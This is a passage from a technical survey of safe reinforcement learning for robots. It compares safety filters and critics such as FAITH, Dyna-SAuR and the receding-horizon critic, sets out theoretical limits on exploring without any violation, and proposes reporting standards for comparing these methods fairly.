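If Q_s(x, u) ≤ 0, some sequence of later actions keeps the system safe forever, so the test checks for viability, not just the next state. The learned test adds a margin δ and accepts an action if Q_s(x, u) + δ ≤ 0. Minimizing Q_s over all actions would take too long, so a second network, the backup actor, learns to supply the least harmful action.

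A third network corrects the nominal action. Its training loss is

‖u − u^r‖² + ρ·max{0, Q_s(x, u) + δ},

where the weight ρ grows during training. In the one-dimensional example, suppose Q_s + δ = u − 0.4. With ρ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at u = 0.75, so the network would execute an action that fails the test. For ρ of at least 1.2, the lowest point is exactly 0.4. On a simple test system, a quarter of the usual final weight let the share of safe episodes fall from 100% to almost zero.

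The same loss also covers states in which no action passes. At 20 m/s and 41 metres from the wall, the car from the earlier sections crosses the two-metre line even under full braking, so a strict projection has no solution. In FAITH, the second term of the loss is then positive for every action, and a large ρ makes the network choose the action with the lowest predicted harm, which is full braking. The predicted harm of an ideal network's action is within D²/ρ of the minimum, where D is the largest distance between two available actions.

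PPO trains the task policy on the reward alone and attributes that reward to the actions the policy proposes. Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem to argue that a perfect filter would not lower the best safe return. They acknowledge that their learned filter has no formal guarantee, because discounting and approximation errors affect the critic.

In Zhang and colleagues' simple test system, a mass on a line must stay within one metre of the centre, although the reward is highest two metres away. From viable starting states, FAITH stayed safe in every test and came within 1% of the best safe return. FAITH also stayed safe in every test of a Safety Gym task in which a car drives in circles, and earned an average return of 19.2. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return fell to 9.0 and the safety rate to 98.4%. Training with the safeguard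 helped much more here than it did with the drone.

The main test used a simulated G1 robot with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of protected regions representing people. In one task it walked, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The alternative safeguard applied a barrier function to the robot's planar velocity, and a larger λ allowed a faster approach. Each entry covers 4,096 episodes.

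| Safeguard | Walking, safe | Walking, return | Pushed, safe | Pushed, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, λ = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, λ = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier, λ = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

While the robot was walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unprotected policy's return and had about two unsafe episodes. The barrier with λ = 1 earned nearly the same return but had about twelve unsafe episodes. After a push, FAITH kept only 65% of the return because the robot sacrificed its balance to fall away from the protected region. FAITH was one percentage point safer than the strictest barrier, but that difference could be due to chance.

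All these safety rates describe trained policies and exclude violations during training. For the two smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues selected the safest of three late versions. The critic learns from unsafe transitions, which the algorithm deliberately keeps in its memory, so FAITH does not offer zero violation during training. Zhang and colleagues also showed a real G1 robot recovering from a light push and falling away from boxes after a strong one, but they did not measure how often it succeeded.

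### A critic that looks half a second ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026), published in the same month, uses a shorter horizon. Its critic estimates whether a walking robot will get through the next H time steps without a failure that ends the episode. The critic learns from recorded runs in which each state is labelled 1 if no failure followed within H steps and 0 otherwise. Failures soon after a state count more in training than later ones.

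Several critics estimate the safety score, and the safeguard uses the more pessimistic estimates. The acceptance test is the familiar condition φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t), where φ is a required minimum score minus the estimated score. One version predicts the next score using a differentiable simulator. The version in the main tests learns directly how an action affects the score, so it needs no dynamics model when it runs.

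The safeguard approximates the test by a linear condition a·u ≥ c and corrects the nominal action to

u = u^r + a·max{0, c − a·u^r}/(‖a‖² + s²/ρ),

where s is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and ρ is the price of violating the condition. If the critics agree, s is zero and the formula is the usual projection. If they disagree, the correction shrinks. For the condition u ≤ 0.4 and a proposal of 1.0, a disagreement with s²/ρ = 1 halves the correction, and the robot executes 0.7.

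With this softening, the safeguard always returns an action, even when no action within the motors' limits meets the safety condition. But the softening also weakens the correction where the critics' estimates are least certain, whereas a Gaussian-process safeguard requires a larger margin there. Using the pessimistic estimates partly compensates, because disagreement between the critics also lowers the predicted safety score, which makes the condition stricter.

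The policy learns through this formula, with an added loss on the squared difference between its average action and the corrected one. Ju and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. On flat and uneven ground, the method completed more episodes than either plain PPO or PPO with a neural barrier function, and it kept higher returns as the disturbances became more frequent. It did better overall with H = 25 steps (half a second) than with 50, because the longer horizon made the critic harder to train and too cautious.

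The method reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. Training also depends on failures, since it stores the states that led to them in a separate memory and keeps replaying those states so that the critic doesn't lose its ability to identify dangerous states. Ju and colleagues leave training on data from a real robot to future work.

### Dyna-SAuR: alternating between filter and policy

The failures that teach a safeguard can also take place inside a learned model. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start with recorded data from the system and repeat three steps:

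1. Fit several neural networks to the data as a dynamics model, and mark the states and actions for which they agree.
2. Train a filter entirely inside this model. The filter has to avoid unsafe states and also places where the networks disagree.
3. Train the policy behind the filter, partly in the model and partly on the real system, and add the new data to the record.

As in CRABS, new data enlarge the region in which the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Dyna-SAuR doesn't need a safe starting policy, but it does need enough initial data to learn a usable first model. It retrains the filter and the policy from scratch in every round.

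The filter network outputs a vector z with a length between 0 and 1. Its direction w = z/‖z‖ says which way the safe actions lie, and its length says how many actions to forbid. With every action component scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the filter accepts an action if

w·u ≥ (2‖z‖ − 1)·Σ|w_i|.

With a single action component, z = −0.3 gives w = −1 and a right side of −0.4, so the filter accepts u ≤ 0.4 and reduces a proposal of 1.0 to 0.4. The boundary always cuts through the range of available actions, so some action always passes. Whether that action is safe depends on how well the network has learned. During training, the network receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays in the safe and well-modelled region and a large penalty for leaving it. A small penalty on the length of z keeps the filter from excluding more actions than necessary.

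Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on two simulated systems, a pole on a cart with a goal near the physical limits and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action components. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with PPO-Lagrangian, an earlier filter-learning method and a model-based algorithm without a safeguard. On the cart, it had at most one failure per seed, which is close to zero violation, but a single failure can wreck a machine. The count also excludes any failures during the initial data collection.

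Dyna-SAuR achieved the highest return of the safety methods on the cart and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. The model-based algorithm without a safeguard achieved a higher return on both tasks. On the cart, the return rose as the reliable region grew to reach the distant goal. On the walker, the return stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the reliable region being hard to expand in so many dimensions.

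## What each method must know before learning starts

Eisele and colleagues' Dyna-SAuR needs recorded data before it can build its first filter. Every other method in this report starts with a simulator, a barrier function, a safe policy or a log of past accidents. An agent that starts with no prior information cannot both learn and avoid every violation.

### Two environments that look the same

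A robot can stay in a room it has already explored, where it earns no reward, or drive through a door. The door leads to a charging station worth a reward of 1 per episode in environment A and to a stairwell in environment B. The robot cannot tell from observation which environment it is in without driving through the door.

Let p be the probability that the robot ever drives through the door. Until it does, its observations follow the same distribution in A and B, and its decisions depend only on those observations, so p is the same in both environments. In B, p is also the probability of a violation, so zero violation requires p = 0. Then the robot never reaches the charging station in A. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ allows p to be as large as δ. With δ = 0.01, the robot collects at most 1% of the available reward in A on average.

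The argument has four premises:

1. What the robot knows in advance fits both environments.
2. Only driving through the door reveals what lies behind it.
3. A single attempt in B is already a violation.
4. Staying in the room is safe, and the robot knows it.

Without the fourth premise, the robot may be unable to avoid violations even by giving up all reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and groups earlier work by how it avoids the problem. Most of that work assumes that the agent can recover from any error, which removes the third premise. Zero-violation exploration cannot make this assumption, because every visit to an unsafe state counts as a violation. The remaining options are prior knowledge, which relaxes the first premise, and outside help, which relaxes the second.

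### Safe actions have to be informative

Theorists usually use regret to measure how much reward an agent loses through caution. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward the best permitted behaviour would collect. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round tends to zero.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) proves a general version of the argument for problems without states. In each round, the agent picks an action and receives a noisy measurement of the constraint at that action. Suppose the agent knows the exact constraint values on a set of safe actions, but any action outside the set could still be unsafe given that knowledge. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by c* per round, any agent that keeps to the constraint has a regret of at least c*T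 over T rounds.

An agent can start with a known safe action and still be unable to learn which other actions are safe. In Sridharan and Yoo's example, an action a is safe if f·a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f, and the agent initially knows only that a = 0 is safe. Measurements at a = 0 average 0 for every f, so repeating that action teaches the agent nothing. The agent can learn if the constraint is instead f·a ≤ b, with a known b > 0, and it knows that all actions of length up to b are safe. In one dimension with b = 1, it can try a = 0.5. If repeated measurements show that f·a = 0.4, then f = 0.8 and every action up to 1.25 is safe. For linear losses in n dimensions, Sridharan and Yoo obtain a regret of order (n/b)√T over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

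A Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly the constraint value can change, is a weaker form of prior knowledge. Given such a bound, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) proves safety with high probability. If the safety margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the agent measures a margin of 0.6, all actions within 0.3 of the measured one are safe. The agent can try one of them, measure again and extend the safe set. It stops where the margin shrinks to the measurement accuracy, so it never reaches a safe region beyond an unsafe gap.

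Smoothness also fails to help if everything is too far from known ground. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give an agent two options per round: abstain for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy whose reward may be arbitrarily negative. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar input. If all T inputs lie at distance T, committing could earn 1 each time or cost LT − 1, and abstaining never reveals which. Suppose both cases are equally likely. An agent that ever commits then has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 500 either way. (The last line of the printed proof multiplies by the smaller of two probabilities, which may be zero. A weighted average of the two cases gives the stated result.)

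Another lower bound applies to agents that accept some violations to learn. For a system with S states and a constraint at every step, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) shows that an algorithm with sublinear regret in all cases must incur a total violation of order √(ST) over T steps. For 100 states and a million steps, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

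### What a known safe policy buys

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove the best-known positive result of this kind in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Their result applies to systems with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities, where the agent learns over K episodes of H steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected cost of an episode must not exceed d. The agent is given a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below d.

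The algorithm repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint of c₀ and d. From then on, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most d and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs meets the limit. The leading term of the regret bound is

H³/(d − c₀) · √(|S|³|A|K),

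apart from constants and logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The average loss per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, and halving the reserve d − c₀ quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same average loss.

The bound is very loose for realistic training budgets. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, d = 2 and c₀ = 1, it falls below the largest possible regret, 10 per episode, only after about 50 million episodes. This estimate includes the second term of the theorem but omits the constants and logarithms.

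"Zero violation" here means that no policy exceeds the limit on expected cost, and the proof relies on the limit applying only to the expectation. In the example, the agent could run an unknown policy in one episode out of nine and the known one otherwise. Even if the unknown policy cost the maximum of 10, the average would be 2, which equals the limit. Liaw and Plaut point out that results of this type generally depend on bounded violations and a known reserve, which let the agent explore aggressively with some probability. A hard constraint rules this out. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 0, no policy can cost less than the limit, so no strictly safe policy exists and the theorem does not apply.

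If the agent knows c₀, the expected cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues prove only that the total excess cost stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes, K. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in this total.

Later methods rely on a similar reserve. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent always has an acceptable policy because policies known to meet the limit with a margin also meet it under every sampled model. Wendl and colleagues use the model's accumulated uncertainty to bound how often their algorithm falls back on its cautious policy. The algorithm may fall back even when the learning policy's action is safe.

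### Knowing what an action changes

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, ask how little data a safeguard needs to satisfy a hard constraint. They consider control-affine systems, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with f entirely unknown. They first prove that knowing the current state is not enough, even if the controller also knows g, because for any action it picks on the boundary of the safe set, some f would immediately carry the system out of the set.

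A controller can do without f if it measures the system's velocity just before the decision. That velocity is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u_last, where u_last is the previous action. The controller can predict the velocity under a new action u by adding g(x)(u − u_last) to the measured velocity, because the unknown f cancels.

One test system follows ẋ = 1.5x + u and must stay within 0.2 of zero. At x = 0.1999, the nominal policy u = −x moves it outwards at about 0.1 per second. Suppose the controller knows only that raising u by 1 raises ẋ by somewhere between 0.5 and 2. Lowering u by slightly more than 0.2 then reverses the motion for any value in that range. In tests on this system, the controller stayed safe from the start, while several adaptive methods needed to collect data first.

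Ray and colleagues prove forward invariance and finite-time convergence for this safeguard. They also prove that it leaves the gradient estimate of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, unbiased. Their assumptions are demanding:

- The engineer supplies a barrier function, the directions in which actions push the state, and bounds on how strongly they push.
- Actions can influence every state variable independently.
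- Actions have no size limit, and the controller reacts in continuous time.

The car from the earlier sections fails the second condition because it has two state variables but only one action. The simulated vehicle in the paper's reinforcement learning test also fails, with four state variables and one steering input. The reported results show no violations in that test, but the printed settings are inconsistent because all state variables start at zero, and the printed barrier function places that state outside the safe set.

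### Where the methods get their knowledge

Each method needs some information about an action before the agent tries it. ISSA uses a simulator to predict the action's outcome, and its bounds on speed and braking rule out environments in which stopping is impossible. Gaussian process methods assume smooth dynamics, so nearby data limit what an untried action can do. A safe starting policy or a backup lets the agent collect data safely, but the agent still needs a model or a smoothness assumption to judge anything new. Logs with unsafe transitions include examples of unsafe actions, but violations had to occur to produce them, and the violation count rarely includes those.

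An agent can also ask a human mentor what to do. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an algorithm must in general either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate of questions can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that would be learnable if catastrophes were impossible. The 2025 paper extends this to systems with infinitely many states, provided that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states. However, the agent's regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions. With n = 4, halving the average regret takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

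The table lists what the main methods need. "Given" includes everything available before the first counted step, in addition to the user's definition of unsafe states.

| Method | Given | Learned | Zero violations | Proved or observed | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear safety layer | Random or logged transitions | Effect of actions on limits | In training, original tasks | Observed | Four-legged robot, with violations |
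| RL-CBF | Rough model, barrier | Model error | In training | Proved with high probability, given a valid barrier | Line of five cars |
| ISSA | Exact simulator, motion limits, index form | Policy only | In training | Proved for idealised conditions; observed | Four-legged robot, 12 actuators |
| CRABS | Safe starting policy | Dynamics, certificate | In training | Observed | Pole on a cart |
| SSAC | Safety index | Effect of actions on index | After convergence, Safety Gym | Observed; convergence proved | Car in simulated traffic, with violations |
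| Neural barrier certificate | No barrier or model | Certificate | Near zero only | Observed | Simulated driving |
| RLBUS | Full equations, backup policies | Extra backup policy | In training | Proved | Pendulum |
| Gaussian-process recovery shield | Backup policy, resting region | Dynamics | After training | Observed; risk bound has gaps | Hopping robot |
| Gaussian-process safety index | Transitions across the state space, smoothness bounds | Dynamics, index weight | In arm tests | Proved with high probability | Safety Gym robot, with violations |
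| On-the-fly bandit exploration | Barrier with reserve, smoothness bounds | Dynamics | From first step | Proved with high probability | Simulated quadrotor |
| KBSE | Kernel, bound on barrier size | Barrier | After training, five of seven tasks | Observed | Simulated humanoid |
| CBF-RL | Barrier for simplified model | Safe habits | In training, navigation task | Observed; bound for simplified model | Real humanoid, after simulation |
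| FAITH | Simulator for unsafe trials | Critic, backup, correction | After training, small tasks | Observed | Humanoid, 29 joints |
| Dyna-SAuR | Initial recorded data | Dynamics, filter | Not reached on every run | Observed | Two-legged walker |
| Ray and colleagues | Barrier, partial effect of actions | Policy only | In training | Proved in continuous time; observed | Vehicle, four state variables |

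The table shows a trade-off between prior knowledge and scale. ISSA is the only method with a proof for the training period that was also tested on a legged robot, and it had an exact copy of the robot's environment. FAITH and KBSE scaled to humanoids by learning from violations. Kushwaha and Biron also name high-dimensional and partially observed systems as the main barrier to scaling.

### Why reward figures cannot be ranked

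ISSA kept 94% of plain PPO's return in Safety Gym, and FAITH kept 97% of the unprotected policy's return on a walking humanoid. These percentages don't establish that FAITH loses less reward, because the tasks place different obstacles between the agent and its reward, and the unprotected policies used as baselines also differ. If a baseline is poorly trained, any safeguard will appear to lose little reward. FAITH could also learn from unsafe trials, which ISSA's safeguard prevented, while ISSA could query the exact outcome of every action.

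Safety results are equally hard to compare because violations can be counted in different ways. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and enters the unsafe region in ten of them, for 50 steps each time. It violates the constraint in 1% of episodes but only 0.05% of steps. If each episode instead ends at the first unsafe step, the rate falls to about 0.001% of steps, and cutting those episodes short lowers the return. The hazard cost in the ISSA tests is a different measure, which depends on how deep the robot is inside the hazard.

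The number of violations also depends on when counting starts. The counts reported for the linear safety layer and CRABS exclude the unprotected runs that came first, so an agent that had to make those early mistakes on the real machine would have a higher total.

A fair comparison would use the same tasks, limits and training budget for every method and report at least the following:

- **Prior knowledge:** every model, simulator, barrier, policy and dataset supplied, with the violations that occurred in producing it.
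- **Violations:** unsafe steps and episodes with at least one unsafe step, for each run from the first interaction onwards, and whether a violation ends the episode.
- **Statistical limits:** the failure rate that the data still allow at a stated confidence level.
- **Reward:** the return with and without the safeguard, next to the best safe return where the system is small enough to compute it.
- **Running cost:** how often the safeguard intervenes, and its slowest response compared with the control period.
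- **Wrong assumptions:** results when the supplied knowledge is off by a stated amount, such as brakes 20% weaker than the engineer specified.
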